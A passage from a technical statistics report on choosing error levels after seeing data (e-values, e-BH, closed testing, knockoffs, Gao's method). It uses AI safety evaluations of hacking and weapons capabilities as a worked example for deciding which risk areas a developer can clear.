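Which e-values give an admissible rule depends on the set of adversaries. If the set includes every function of the data, any e-value with expected value exactly 1 does so under some technical conditions, provided its values match the available losses. Chugg and colleagues call this result "disappointingly liberal", because many such e-values have little to do with the alternative hypothesis. If the set contains only fixed levels, the e-value must also increase with the likelihood ratio. With just one level, the theorem reduces to the Neyman-Pearson lemma, the classical result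 that the likelihood ratio test has the best chance of detecting a given alternative. Narrowing the set changes only how the rules compare on missed detections, so the limit on false rejections still covers every adversary.

Grünwald had already shown that admissible rules are based on e-values, but he counts a rule as inadmissible only if another safe rule does at least as well on every data set, apart from sets of probability zero. Chugg and colleagues compare rules on average, which eliminates more of them. Their full classification is for continuous data, with one distribution under the null hypothesis and one under the alternative. It does not apply to the hacking test, where the data are counts and the null hypothesis covers every rate from 20% upwards. However, the link between admissible rules and e-values does extend to broader null hypotheses.

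Some readers will object to replacing an error probability with an expected loss. Chugg and colleagues reply that decision theory has always worked with expected losses, and that their framework and Grünwald's appear to be the only option for people who want post hoc levels but also want to keep error levels, power and accept-or-reject decisions. The second argument is practical and will not persuade someone who needs to know the probability of a false clearance, but that person can still fix the level in advance.

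### The loss of power in a single test

A test that lets the level be chosen after seeing the results is less likely to detect a real effect. Koning considers a single observation from a normal distribution with a variance of 1, where the mean is 0 under the null hypothesis and 1 under the alternative. At a level of 0.05, the usual test rejects when the likelihood ratio reaches 3.14. A test that uses the likelihood ratio as an e-value rejects only when it reaches 20. The observation then has to be at least 3.50 instead of 1.64, and if the mean is 1, the chance of a rejection falls from about 26% to 0.6%.

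One observation carries little information, so this is a harsh example. In the hacking test, with the bet on a rate of 10%, the results compare as follows:

| Successes in 50 tasks | Ordinary p-value | e-value | Post hoc p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.00001 | 361 | 0.003 |
| 1 | 0.0002 | 160 | 0.006 |
| 2 | 0.001 | 71 | 0.014 |
| 3 | 0.006 | 32 | 0.032 |
| 4 | 0.019 | 14.1 | 0.071 |
| 5 | 0.048 | 6.3 | 0.16 |

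At the 0.05 level, the ordinary test clears the model at five successes or fewer, and the e-value test at three or fewer. If the true rate is 10%, the chance of clearing the model drops from 62% with the ordinary test to 25% with the e-value test. At a true rate of 5% it drops from 96% to 76%, and at 20% from 4.8% to 0.6%. Because the null hypothesis here is that the model is dangerous, the loss of power means the developer fails to clear more safe models.

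The loss is milder for confidence intervals. For the mean of a normal distribution, Grünwald finds that a 95% interval based on e-values is about 1.4 times as wide as the usual one when the sample size and level are the ones the analyst planned for. Making it as narrow as the usual interval would take roughly 1.9 times as many observations. Grünwald thinks the flexibility is worth this loss.

The loss of power comes from leaving the level open, so an analyst can avoid it by fixing the level in advance. For example, an e-value could equal 20 if the ordinary p-value is 0.05 or lower and 0 otherwise. It would reject at 0.05 exactly when the usual test does, so it would have the same power. But it could never support a rejection at 0.01, even if the model failed all 50 tasks. A developer who is certain to use 0.05 should probably use the ordinary test.

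Randomisation recovers some of the power. When e is below 1/α, the analyst can reject with probability α × e and keep the guarantee. In the hacking test, this would raise the chance of clearing a model with a true rate of 10% from 25% to about 47%. But with four successes, the developer would have to use a random draw with a 70% chance of declaring the model safe, and probably no one would accept that.

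Power is also an awkward way to compare post hoc tests, because an analyst who reports the post hoc p-value always rejects at that level. Koning instead aims to make the post hoc p-value small when the null hypothesis is false. This requires choosing between moderately small values most of the time and a smaller chance of tiny ones. If each tenfold reduction is equally valuable, the best e-value is the likelihood ratio.

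### Averaging and multiplying e-values

Independent e-values can be combined by multiplying them. The product is also an e-value, because its expected value is the product of their expected values. Suppose the developer draws a second, independent batch of 50 tasks and the model succeeds on five of them. The second e-value is 6.3, and the product is about 88, which is enough to reject at 0.05 although neither batch was enough alone. In betting terms, the sceptic has staked her winnings from the first batch on the second. The product of two independent p-values is not generally a valid p-value. If both null hypotheses are true and the p-values are exact, their product is 0.01 or lower about 5.6% of the time, rather than at most 1%.

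The developer may even run the second batch because the first looked promising. Ramdas and Wang explain that the product is still an e-value when the decision to collect more data depended on earlier results. They also give a reason to avoid e-values that can equal zero, which is that a single zero makes the whole product zero, however strong the evidence from earlier or later batches.

An average of e-values is also an e-value, even if they are not independent. A sceptic who is unsure whether the true rate is 10% or 5% can therefore hedge by betting half a dollar on each. With four successes, the two bets return 14.1 and 10.6 times the stake, so the combined e-value is about 12.3, a little worse than betting on 10% alone. With no successes, they return 361 and about 5,400 times the stake, and the average is close to 2,900. Averaging also works for e-values from tests that share tasks or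 an automated grader, where multiplication would be unsafe.

Another advantage of likelihood ratios is that they don't depend on when the researcher planned to stop collecting data. Ramdas and Wang illustrate this with eight coin tosses, of which seven come up heads, including the last five. If the researcher planned to toss the coin eight times, the p-value for a fair coin is 0.035. If she planned to stop after five heads in a row, it is 0.078. Someone who has only the data cannot tell which p-value is right. The likelihood ratio is the same under both plans and is a valid e-value under either, as long as the record includes every toss.

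## Choosing the level and the list of discoveries together

When an evaluation covers several risk areas, the developer has to decide which areas to clear and what error level to report, and would probably like to see the results first. With BH, making either decision after seeing the results can break the FDR guarantee. With e-values, the developer can make both decisions then and keep the guarantee, mainly because an average of e-values is also an e-value, regardless of how the tests are related.

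### The e-BH procedure

Wang and Ramdas adapted the BH procedure to e-values in 2022. Their version, e-BH, works as follows:

1. Sort the m e-values from largest to smallest.
2. Find the largest k for which the kth e-value is at least m/(kα).
3. Reject the k null hypotheses with the largest e-values. If there is no such k, reject nothing.

As Xu and colleagues note, this is BH with 1/e in place of each p-value.

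Suppose a developer runs the hacking test and similar tests for biological and chemical weapons, and the e-values are 10, 10 and 1. With α = 0.15, clearing one area requires the largest e-value to be at least 20, clearing two requires the second largest to be at least 10, and clearing all three requires the third largest to be at least about 6.7. Only the condition for two areas holds, so e-BH clears hacking and biology.

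Unlike BH, e-BH works under any dependence, so the tests can share tasks or an automated grader. The proof is short:

1. If e-BH makes k discoveries at level α, each has an e-value of at least m/(kα). So 1/k is at most α × e/m for each of them.
2. The FDP is the sum of 1/k over the false discoveries. It is therefore at most α/m times the sum of their e-values, and so at most α/m times the sum of the e-values of all the true null hypotheses.
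3. Each of those e-values has an expected value of at most 1, and there are at most m of them. The expected FDP is therefore at most α.

The last step only adds expected values, and the expected value of a sum is the sum of the expected values even when the quantities are dependent. The matching step in the proof for BH divides by the number of discoveries, which depends on all the p-values, so the dependence between them matters.

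Dividing the second step by α gives a limit on FDP/α that contains neither α nor k. This limit holds at every level at once, so the analyst can choose the level after seeing the results, as with a single e-value. The smallest level at which e-BH rejects the hypotheses with the k largest e-values is m/(k × eₖ), where eₖ is the kth largest e-value. In the example, this level is 0.30 for one area, 0.15 for two and 1 for all three.

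The proof also shows that e-BH wastes evidence, because it counts each discovery's e-value only up to the common threshold and ignores the e-values of hypotheses that are not on the list.

### The e-Closure Principle

Xu and colleagues recover much of that evidence by checking a proposed list against every set of hypotheses that might be the true nulls. They call this the e-Closure Principle. It has three steps:

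1. For each set S of null hypotheses, choose a statistic e(S) that is an e-value if all the hypotheses in S are true.
2. For a proposed list R, calculate what the FDP would be if S were exactly the set of true null hypotheses. This is the share of R that belongs to S, written FDP(R, S).
3. Accept R at level α if e(S) is at least FDP(R, S)/α for every S.

The true null hypotheses form a set N, which is one of the sets the analyst has checked. By the condition for N, the actual FDP is at most α × e(N). Since e(N) has an expected value of at most 1, the FDR is at most α. The analyst checks the conditions for the other sets only because she doesn't know which set is N.

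If each hypothesis has its own e-value, the natural choice for e(S) is the average of the e-values for the hypotheses in S. Xu and colleagues call the resulting procedure closed e-BH. It accepts every list that e-BH would return, and often longer ones. Like e-BH, it works under any dependence among the e-values.

The e-values 1, 10 and 10 come from an example in Vovk (2026), in *Tuning the false discovery rate in the closed eBH procedure*. For the list "hacking and biology", the checks are:

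| Set S of true null hypotheses | Average e-value | FDP of the list | Level needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking | 10 | 1/2 | 0.05 |
| Biology | 10 | 1/2 | 0.05 |
| Chemistry | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Hacking, biology | 10 | 1 | 0.10 |
| Hacking, chemistry | 5.5 | 1/2 | 0.091 |
| Biology, chemistry | 5.5 | 1/2 | 0.091 |
| All three | 7 | 1 | 0.143 |

The last column is the FDP divided by the average e-value. The list has to pass every check, so its level is the largest value in that column, 1/7 (about 0.143). With e-BH, the level was 0.15.

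With closed e-BH, evidence about one area can affect whether another is cleared. Suppose there are only two areas and α is 0.05. If hacking has an e-value of 36 and biology has 0, the developer can clear neither, because their average is 18 and clearing hacking requires an average of 20. If biology's e-value rises to 4, the average reaches 20 and the developer can clear hacking, but not biology. With e-values of 30 for hacking and 10 for biology, the developer can clear both, although testing biology alone at 0.05 would require an e-value of 20. Someone who cares mainly about biological weapons may not like clearing biology on such weak evidence, which is possible because closed e-BH controls the FDR instead of the FWER.

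Conversely, every method that keeps the FDR at or below α is e-Closure with some choice of e-values. For such a method, we can define e(S) as the FDP of its list, calculated as if S were the true set, divided by α. When S is the true set, e(S) has expected value FDR/α, which is at most 1, so it is an e-value. An inefficient method has e-values that average less than 1, and replacing them with larger ones can improve it.

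Logical links between hypotheses can also help, because the analyst can skip any set that could not be the exact set of true nulls. Xu and colleagues give the example of comparing four quantities in pairs, which makes six hypotheses of equality. If A equals B and B equals C, then A equals C. Constraints like this make 49 of the 63 non-empty sets impossible. With α = 0.05 and e-values of 80, 20, 20, 0, 0 and 0, where the first three are for the comparisons of A with each of the others, closed e-BH rejects one hypothesis if it checks every set and three if it skips the impossible ones.

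### Which choices can wait

The limit on the FDP, α × e(N), is the same for every list that passes the checks, so it holds for whichever list the analyst picks, even the one with the most false discoveries. De Heide describes the result as a menu of lists.

Suppose the e-values are 40 for hacking, 10 for biology and 10 for chemistry, and α is 0.05. Plain e-BH clears nothing. Besides the empty list, closed e-BH allows hacking alone, hacking with biology, or hacking with chemistry. The developer can pick any of these after seeing the results, for instance because one area matters more for the product. The developer cannot clear all three areas. If both biology and chemistry were false discoveries, two-thirds of the list would be wrong, so their average e-value would have to be at least 13.3, but it is 10. The developer also cannot start with hacking and biology and then drop hacking, because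 biology alone would need an e-value of 20.

Some restriction on the choice of list is unavoidable. According to Xu and colleagues, Finner and Roters showed in 2001 that if the FDR guarantee covers every subset of a list, the method must also control the FWER. How much choice remains depends on the data. In brain imaging, for example, researchers usually interpret significant locations in clusters, and they can claim FDR control for a cluster only if it is among the lists the method allows.

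The analyst can also choose the error measure after seeing the results. To control the FWER, the analyst replaces the FDP in the third step with a loss of 1 if R and S have any hypothesis in common and 0 otherwise. The e-values and the limit α × e(N) stay the same. In the example, hacking alone also passes the FWER test at 0.05. The developer could therefore report two tiers, with hacking cleared under the FWER and "hacking and biology" under the FDR.

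Xu and colleagues suggest using the FDR if the list of discoveries is long and the FWER if it is short, because an FDR is not very informative for a list of two or three. The guarantee is an average over both outcomes, so it may not hold separately for the studies that switched to the FWER.

The analyst can choose the level α after seeing the data only if the e-values do not depend on α. In that case, the loss divided by α is at most e(N) for every level, error measure and list on the menu. The expected ratio is therefore at most 1 even if the analyst chooses all three after seeing the data. Xu and colleagues also prove the converse, that any method allowing all these choices after seeing the data must come from a set of e-values that do not depend on α.

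This condition excludes BH. In terms of e-values, BH assigns m/(α × the number of discoveries) to each discovery and zero to every other hypothesis. If the analyst changes α after seeing the data, these numbers change too and may no longer be e-values. Some methods for converting p-values into e-values have the same problem because they are designed for a particular level. An analyst can still use such a conversion and report a different level afterwards, as long as she fixes the conversion's level beforehand.

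### List size and level

Closed e-BH gives every list a smallest level at which it passes. Vovk calculates the lowest level available for each list size, which he calls the frontier. He shows that the best list of a given size always consists of the hypotheses with the largest e-values. For 1, 10 and 10, the results are as follows, with the FWER added for comparison:

| Areas cleared | e-BH | Closed e-BH | FWER, same averages |
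|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3/10 | 2/11 | 2/11 |
| 2 | 3/20 | 1/7 | 2/11 |
| 3 | 1 | 1/3 | 1 |

Clearing both hacking and biology gives a lower level than clearing hacking alone. If the developer clears only hacking, the hardest check is the one where hacking and chemistry are both at the dangerous level. The average e-value is then 5.5 and the whole list is wrong, so the level has to be 1/5.5, or 2/11. If the developer also clears biology, only half the list is wrong in that case. The hardest check is then the one where all three areas are at the dangerous level. The whole list is wrong there, but the average e-value is 7, so the level falls to 1/7.

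Clearing just one area makes no sense here for an analyst who wants more discoveries and a lower level. The sensible options are to clear none, two at level 1/7, or three at level 1/3. Vovk's algorithm finds the whole frontier of such options in time proportional to the square of the number of hypotheses, so it can handle thousands of them. The analyst can then choose by eye or use a formula that weighs the number of discoveries against the level, which she doesn't need to pick in advance.

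Suppose each correct clearance is worth 1, each false one is worth −c, and the developer treats the reported level as the share of clearances that are false. If c is zero, clearing three areas is worth 3 × 2/3 = 2 and clearing two is worth about 1.7, so three is better. If c is 3, clearing two is worth about 0.86 and clearing three is worth −1. If c is above 6, clearing none is best. For a model that might help someone make a weapon, a c well above 6 seems realistic, and these e-values would be too weak to justify clearing any area.

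### When the average level is too low

The last calculation treated the reported level as an estimate of the FDP. Vovk gives an example in which this estimate is badly wrong, even on average. The example has two null hypotheses, and only the first is true. In this report's terms, the model is at the dangerous level in hacking but not in biology. The e-value for hacking is 2 or 0 with equal probability, so its expected value is 1, and the e-value for biology is always 100. The developer reports the longest list with a level of at most 0.25.

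| | Hacking e-value is 2 | Hacking e-value is 0 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Areas cleared | Both | Biology only | |
| Reported level | 0.25 | 0.02 | 0.135 |
| FDP | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 |
| FDP divided by level | 2 | 0 | 1 |

The expected ratio is exactly 1, so the guarantee holds. A reader who averaged the reported levels over many such studies would expect 13.5% of the clearances on a typical list to be false, but the true figure would be 25%. The two differ because errors occur only when the reported level is high, and the studies with no errors lower the average level.

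A procedure can be post hoc valid and still have an FDR above its average reported level. Zhu and Simeone (2026), in *Beyond Fixed False Discovery Rates*, say that post hoc validity makes the average reported level an approximate upper bound on the FDR, and that the approximation is most informative when the level varies little from one study to the next. Their derivation drops a term for the covariance between the FDP and the level. In Vovk's example, the level varies more than twelvefold and the covariance is large, so the approximation fails. In the two data sets where Zhu and Simeone compared the averages, the average level was above the average FDP, as they had predicted.

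Vovk offers a version of the procedure that keeps the average FDP at or below the average reported level. The analyst fixes a reference level c in advance. The level of a list is then the largest value, over all sets S, of FDP(R, S) − c × (e(S) − 1). With c = 0.25, the developer in the example would report 0.25 in both cases, which matches the average FDP. But the reported level can never be lower than c × (1 − the smallest e-value). Biology's e-value of 100 would normally support a very low level, but when hacking has an e-value of zero, the developer cannot report anything below 0.25. Vovk doubts that this version offers much more than fixing the level at c from the start.

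### The cost in discoveries

With e-values, the developer may have to report a higher level to clear the same areas. Suppose the model succeeds on 4 of 50 tasks in each of three areas. Each p-value is 0.019, so BH at 0.05 clears all three, provided its assumption about dependence holds. Each e-value, from the earlier bet on a 10% success rate, is 14.1, so both e-BH and closed e-BH need a level of about 0.071 to clear any area.

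Xu and colleagues compared several procedures on real data. One of them, Benjamini-Yekutieli (BY), is BH with the level divided by 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/m, which makes it valid under any dependence. For several thousand hypotheses the divisor is about nine. They also tested closed BY, an improvement based on e-Closure, and closed e-BH applied to converted p-values. At a level of 0.05 the numbers of discoveries were:

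| Data | Hypotheses | BY | Closed e-BH, converted p-values | Closed BY | BH |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart attack trial | 15 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| NAEP | 34 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 11 |
| fdrtool example | 4,289 | 129 | 144 | 145 | 767 |
| Van de Vijver | 4,919 | 614 | 672 | 677 | 1,340 |
| Golub | 7,128 | 617 | 640 | 648 | 1,249 |

Closed BY always makes at least as many discoveries as BY, but in the three large data sets it makes between a fifth and about half as many as BH. Most of that gap probably comes from allowing any dependence, since BY also makes fewer discoveries than BH.

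All four procedures ran at a level fixed in advance, and both e-value methods used a conversion built for that level, so these figures do not show how many discoveries an analyst loses by choosing the level after seeing the results. An analyst who built the conversion for 0.05 could later report results at 0.10, but she could not expect the number of discoveries that Xu and colleagues found at 0.10, because they rebuilt the conversion for that level.

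Another of their comparisons does allow α to be chosen after seeing the results, because its e-values do not depend on α. The data are monthly returns on cryptocurrencies from 2015 to 2021, and each e-value comes from an investment strategy that tests whether a coin had a positive return. For 426 coins and a buy-and-hold strategy, e-BH made 3 discoveries at 0.05 and closed e-BH made 9. At 0.20, they made 18 and 68. An analyst using closed e-BH could therefore see the 9 discoveries at 0.05, move to 0.20 and report 68 without losing post hoc validity.

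### Late levels for the familywise error rate

Hartog and Lei (2026) study only the FWER in *Family-wise Error Rate Control with E-values*. They prove that closed testing with e-values is post hoc valid whichever null hypotheses are true.

The p-value equivalent, Holm's method, improves on the Bonferroni correction and controls the FWER at a fixed level, but it fails when the analyst chooses the level after seeing the results. Hartog and Lei consider an analyst who reports the smallest level at which Holm's method rejects at least one hypothesis. If the p-values are independent and at least one null hypothesis is true, her expected ratio is infinite under mild conditions.

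e-Holm is a version of Holm's method that uses averages of e-values. Its threshold starts at 1/α and rises, for every e-value below 1/α, by the amount that e-value falls short. The method rejects each hypothesis whose e-value is at least the threshold. With α = 0.05 and e-values of 40 for hacking and 10 for each of two other areas, the threshold is 20 + 10 + 10 = 40, so the developer can just clear hacking. The threshold is lower when most areas have strong evidence, because only e-values below 1/α raise it. The Bonferroni correction applied to 1/e would require an e-value of 60 regardless of the evidence in the other areas.

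In simulations with 20 hypotheses and data arriving over time, e-Holm never made its first rejection later than Holm's method, and often made it at the same time. The comparison favors e-values because the p-values came from the same betting process. Hartog and Lei acknowledge that when the sample size is fixed and the model is standard, the best e-values can be much less powerful than the best p-values, and that better ways of combining e-values generally don't make up for the lost power. A set of safety tests with a fixed number of tasks is close to that situation.

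### Knockoffs and conformal selection

Post hoc levels are also useful for choosing which variables matter. In a clinical trial, researchers may want to know which of 10 to 50 patient characteristics affect the outcome. The knockoff filter gives each variable an artificial copy that the analyst generates without using the outcome. A variable scores above zero if it looks more important than its copy and below zero if it looks less important. For an irrelevant variable the sign is a coin flip, so the number of large negative scores indicates how many of the large positive ones are false discoveries. The filter selects the variables above a cut-off t, chosen so that

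(1 + number of scores at or below −t) / (number of scores at or above t) ≤ α.

Because of the 1 in the numerator, the filter must select at least 1/α variables or none. With α = 0.20 the minimum is five, which is a problem if only three variables matter. Fischer and Sechidis (2025), in *Choosing the nominal level post-hoc with knockoffs using e-values*, simulated that case 2,000 times. In 1,490 runs the ordinary filter selected no variables, while their e-value version selected 3.27 on average, at an average level of 0.313. In the other 510 runs both versions made the same discoveries, but the e-value version reported an average level of 0.178.

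Fischer and Sechidis call this a "free lunch" because their method never makes fewer discoveries than the ordinary filter and reports a higher level only when that filter would have found nothing. This is true of the results, but the guarantee is different. The ordinary filter keeps the FDR at or below 0.20, while the new method limits only the expected ratio. Its reported level averaged about 0.28 over all 2,000 runs, though the average FDP stayed below 0.20 in the simulations. The analyst must still fix one setting of the filter in advance, and that setting acts as a target level.

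With knockoffs, an analyst can choose the list of discoveries after seeing the results without raising the error level. Xu and colleagues give an example with six variables and α = 0.4 in which the knockoff filter selects four. With their closed version of the filter, the analyst can instead report any three of those four at the same level.

Zhu and Simeone apply the idea to conformal selection, which picks candidates whose unknown outcomes are likely to be good enough, such as compounds to test in a laboratory. The analyst has past cases with known outcomes and a model that gives each case a score. A candidate's e-value is its score divided by the average of its own score and all the past scores. If there are 99 past scores with an average of 1 and a candidate scores 25, its e-value is 25/1.24, or about 20. The method assumes the past cases and the candidates are exchangeable, meaning their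 order carries no information.

The user then looks at the levels that plain e-BH gives for each list size and picks whichever suits the budget. Zhu and Simeone compared this with three alternatives on data about student recruitment and space shuttle sensors:

- Reporting the BH level chosen after the fact gave an average ratio of FDP to level above 1.
- Choosing the level on half of the past cases and testing with the other half kept the ratio below 1. However, it often selected too few candidates in the shuttle data.
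- A bound on the FDP that holds for all lists at once with 90% probability was also safe, but it gave needlessly high levels.

The e-value method met the size requirement every time, with an average ratio close to 1. It also did so on another data set, of musk molecules, but its FDP there was noticeably higher than that of ordinary conformal selection.

The amount of past data limits how low the level can go. With n past cases, no e-value can exceed n + 1. The recruitment experiment had 85 past cases and 85 candidates, so a list of k candidates could not have a level below about 1/k. A user who wanted a level of 0.05 had to select at least 20 candidates, however strong the evidence was for the best few.

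## Other methods that take the level from the data

E-values let an analyst choose almost any level after seeing the results, but they usually yield fewer discoveries than p-values. Other methods start from p-values but have other limitations. Some replace the level with an upper bound on the FDP, some hide part of the data while the analyst chooses the level, and others allow only levels that rise with the evidence.

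### One bound for every list

In *Multiple Testing for Exploratory Research*, Goeman and Solari (2011) let the researcher pick any list of discoveries and then give her an upper bound on the number of false ones in it. In the usual procedure, she sets an error rate and gets a list back. The bounds for all possible lists are correct simultaneously with a probability she fixes in advance, say 95%. She can therefore look at every list and its bound before picking one, and she can drop discoveries from a list without invalidating the bounds.

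The bounds come from closed testing, which, like e-Closure, checks every set of hypotheses that might be the true nulls:

1. For each set of hypotheses, test at level 0.05 whether all of them are true.
2. Rule out a set only if the test rejects both that set and every larger set that contains it.
3. For a proposed list, find the largest subset that is not ruled out. Its size is the bound on the number of false discoveries.

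The true null hypotheses form one of these sets, and the test of that set has at most a 5% chance of wrongly rejecting it. If the test does not reject the set, step 2 cannot rule out any part of it. The false discoveries on any list are part of this set, so their number cannot exceed the bound. All the bounds are correct together because they depend on this one test.

Goeman and Solari give an example with p-values of 0.051, 0.064, 0.097 and 0.108. All four are above 0.05, but if the tests are independent, a researcher can be 95% confident that at least two of the first three null hypotheses are false, though she cannot say which two. In another example, BH finds no significant effects among 16 possible side effects of a drug. A researcher who notices that three of the smaller p-values concern the digestive system can still claim, with 95% confidence, that the drug causes at least one of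 those three problems.

Choosing the list after seeing the data can weaken the bound. Goeman and Solari used a standard algorithm to pick four of ten body measurements as predictors of body mass. The bound guaranteed that at least one of the four was relevant. If they had named the same four in advance, it would have guaranteed at least two.

Closed testing needs 2^m − 1 tests for m hypotheses, so large studies need shortcuts. Katsevich and Ramdas give a simple formula for independent p-values. With 95% confidence, the number of false discoveries among the k smallest p-values is at most

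2.16 × (1 + m × the kth smallest p-value), rounded down, for every k at once.

They also have a version for knockoffs, which they applied to genetic data from the UK Biobank. An earlier analysis with an FDR of 0.1 had linked 1,460 regions of the genome to platelet count and 50 to diabetes. Requiring 95% confidence that the FDP was at most 0.1 left 813 regions for platelet count and none for diabetes.

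*Everywhere Valid Bounds on False Discovery Proportions in Conformal Inference* (Song, Jin and Candès, 2026) gives tighter bounds for conformal p-values, which rank each new case against past cases. If the cases are exchangeable, the joint distribution of the ranks is known whatever the data look like, so a computer can simulate how many small p-values to expect by chance. On data about drugs and their targets, the 90% bound held at every cut-off in 92 of 100 runs. Song and colleagues also imitated an analyst who raises the BH level in steps of 0.05 until she has selected 5% of the candidates. Her final BH level understated the true FDP, while their bound consistently covered it. They acknowledge that a bound for all cut-offs can be conservative at any single one.

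A researcher can also accept less confidence. *Flexible control of the median of the false discovery proportion* (Hemerik, Solari and Goeman, 2022) offers a bound on the FDP that holds with a probability of only 50%. The method assumes that p-values of true null hypotheses are at least as common near 1 as near 0, so the number of p-values near 1 indicates how many of the small ones are false discoveries. The researcher can raise her target FDP after seeing the data, for example from 0.05 to 0.1. In simulations with 1,000 hypotheses, the method detected nearly as many real effects as BH at 0.05 (for example, 43% against 50%). But the FDP can exceed the target up to half the time, and the guarantee doesn't limit by how much.

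### Hiding which p-values are real

BH inversion, which raises the BH level until the list is long enough, has no FDR guarantee. Gao's replacement works as follows:

1. Before seeing the data, fix a target number of discoveries, K, and a range of acceptable levels.
2. Draw B random numbers between 0 and 1, which behave like p-values of true null hypotheses. Mix these synthetic values with the m real p-values and remove the labels. The default for B is m.
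3. For any cut-off t, about B × t of the synthetic values should be at or below it. Subtract this from the number of pooled values at or below t to estimate how many real ones there are. Find the smallest t at which the estimate reaches K.
4. Set the level at about m × t/K, or at the nearest end of the acceptable range.
5. Restore the labels. Replace each real p-value with (1 + the number of synthetic values at or below it)/(B + 1), and run BH on the results at the chosen level.

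Consider a real p-value whose null hypothesis is true. It and the B synthetic values are independent draws from the same distribution, so nothing in the unlabelled pool shows which of these B + 1 values is the real one. Its rank among them is equally likely to be anything from 1 to B + 1, whatever level the pool suggested. The test in step 5 uses only such ranks, so the usual proof for BH works as if the level had been fixed in advance. The result is

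E[FDP | reported level] ≤ reported level.

Under Gao's guarantee, the FDP averages at most 0.10 among studies that report a level of 0.10. This is stronger than post hoc validity. In Vovk's example with two hypotheses, the studies that reported a level of 0.25 had an FDP of 0.5, which Gao's guarantee rules out.

Koning proved that no useful test can keep the distortion at or below 1 at every level for every possible late choice. Gao avoids this problem by restricting the choice. The level can depend on the unlabelled pool in any way, so an analyst could inspect the pool and choose the level by eye. But Gao's proof no longer applies if she has already seen the real p-values, or if she redraws the synthetic ones until she likes the result.

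Gao ran simulations with 1,000 hypotheses, of which 200 were false nulls, and a target of 100 discoveries. The procedure made 102.9 discoveries on average, at a mean level of 0.167. Choosing the level from a second, independent data set of the same size gave 100.4 discoveries at 0.156, so the procedure loses little by hiding the labels here. The e-value methods and FDP bounds often gave levels near the permitted maximum of 0.30 and still made fewer discoveries.

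On the breast cancer data, again with a target of 50 genes and a maximum level of 0.50, the results were:

| Method | Reported level | Genes |
|---|---|---|
| Raising the BH level (no guarantee) | 0.22 | 51 |
| Gao | 0.24 | 64 |
| Katsevich and Ramdas, converted bound | 0.50 | 28 |
| Song and colleagues, converted bound | 0.50 | 0 |
| e-BH, two versions | 0.50 | 0 |

The conversion puts the FDP bounds at a disadvantage because it makes them larger. If a bound fails with probability at most δ, Gao adds √δ to it and reports the sum as the level. At 99% confidence, this adds 0.10 to every level. When the bound holds, the ratio of the FDP to the level is at most 1/(1 + √δ). When it fails, the level is still at least √δ, so the ratio is at most 1/√δ. Weighted by their probabilities, these limits average to at most 1, which gives post hoc validity. A researcher who is satisfied with a confidence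 statement can use the original bound instead.

More seriously, Gao's theorem requires independent p-values. P-values for genes measured in the same 15 tumours are unlikely to be independent, so the 0.24 is less reliable than it looks.

### Levels that rise with the evidence

*The stable false discovery rate* (Ramdas, 2026) shows that ordinary BH can run at a level that depends on the p-values, as long as stronger evidence, meaning smaller p-values, never lowers the level. Under the positive dependence that BH already needs, the expected ratio of the FDP to the level is at most 1. If the level also has a ceiling q, fixed in advance, the FDR is at most q.

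The proof requires that BH's p-value cut-off (the level times the number of discoveries, divided by m) never increase when p-values increase. This holds when the level is fixed, because the number of discoveries never increases when p-values do. It also holds when the level is chosen from the data, as long as the level never increases when p-values do.

The condition rules out most of the choices analysts are tempted to make after seeing the results. An analyst who reports 0.01 when the p-value allows it and 0.05 otherwise is lowering the level as the evidence gets stronger. Moving from 0.05 to 0.10 because nothing was significant raises the level when the evidence is weak. In the example of five risk areas, a developer might raise the level from 0.05 to 0.06 because the fourth area, with a p-value of 0.045, narrowly missed. With a p-value of 0.04 there, the developer would have kept the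 level at 0.05, so a smaller p-value would have led to a lower level.

The remaining policy is to tolerate more errors when the evidence is strong overall. Ramdas suggests the level q × S/(1 + S), where S measures the total evidence in a pilot analysis of the same p-values. The level is q/2 when S = 1 and 3q/4 when S = 3. Such a policy never makes a discovery that BH at q would not, and BH at q has the same limit on its FDR. The policy only allows a lower reported level when the evidence is weak, and the FDR can still be higher than the average reported level, as in Vovk's example.

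### A few related tests

Most of these methods are designed for hundreds or thousands of hypotheses. A safety evaluation may cover only a few risk areas, and its tests may share tasks or an automated grader. The five p-values from the earlier example, 0.012, 0.019, 0.028, 0.045 and 0.310, show how much this matters. BH at 0.05 cleared the first three areas. With closed testing at 95% confidence, what the developer can say about those three depends on the test used for each set:

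| Test for each set | Dependence allowed | Correct clearances among the three |
|---|---|---|
| Fisher | None | All three |
| Simes | Positive | At least one |
| Hommel | Any | No guarantee |

Fisher's test combines all the p-values in a set, and here it only just clears the third area. It is hard to justify if the evaluations share a grader. Simes's test rejects a set if BH would reject anything in it, and Hommel's test is a stricter version of Simes's. The developer has to pick one of the three before seeing the results.

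The formula from Katsevich and Ramdas also requires independence, and its bound on the number of false discoveries is never below two. The bound is therefore uninformative for a list of one or two areas, and a list needs at least 20 discoveries for its FDP bound to be as low as 0.10.

The median method has the opposite problem. With cut-offs up to 0.1, as in the simulations by Hemerik and colleagues, it would report no false clearances among the first four areas, because no p-value is above 0.9. If a model were exactly at the dangerous level in all five areas and the tests were independent, there would be about a 26% chance of no p-value above 0.9 and at least one below 0.1. The developer would then wrongly clear at least one area and report an FDP of zero. A 26% chance of this error is within the 50% guarantee, but hardly low enough for a release decision.

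Gao's procedure also works poorly with only five areas. With five synthetic values, no converted p-value can be below 1/6, so the developer could not clear even all five areas at a level below about 0.17, however strong the evidence. Adding synthetic values makes the converted p-values finer-grained but the level noisier. About five of 99 synthetic values will fall below 0.05, give or take two, which is a lot of noise when there are only five real values. Shared tasks would also undermine the argument about ranks, because the other p-values could reveal which value in the pool is real.

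BH with a rising level works with a small number of areas and with positive dependence, but it does not allow the late choices a developer is most likely to want. If the developer does not know how the tests are related, closed testing can still use a Bonferroni correction within each set. This would clear any area where the model succeeded on three or fewer of 50 tasks. But with so few areas, it has little advantage over an ordinary FWER method at a level fixed in advance.

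## When AI developers set and change their thresholds

Methods for choosing an error level late require an error level, and none of the capability thresholds that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have published includes one. These companies mostly describe dangerous abilities in words, and their staff decide later which tests and scores count as evidence. Their documented changes have been to capability thresholds, tests and safeguards.

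### What the frameworks fix in advance

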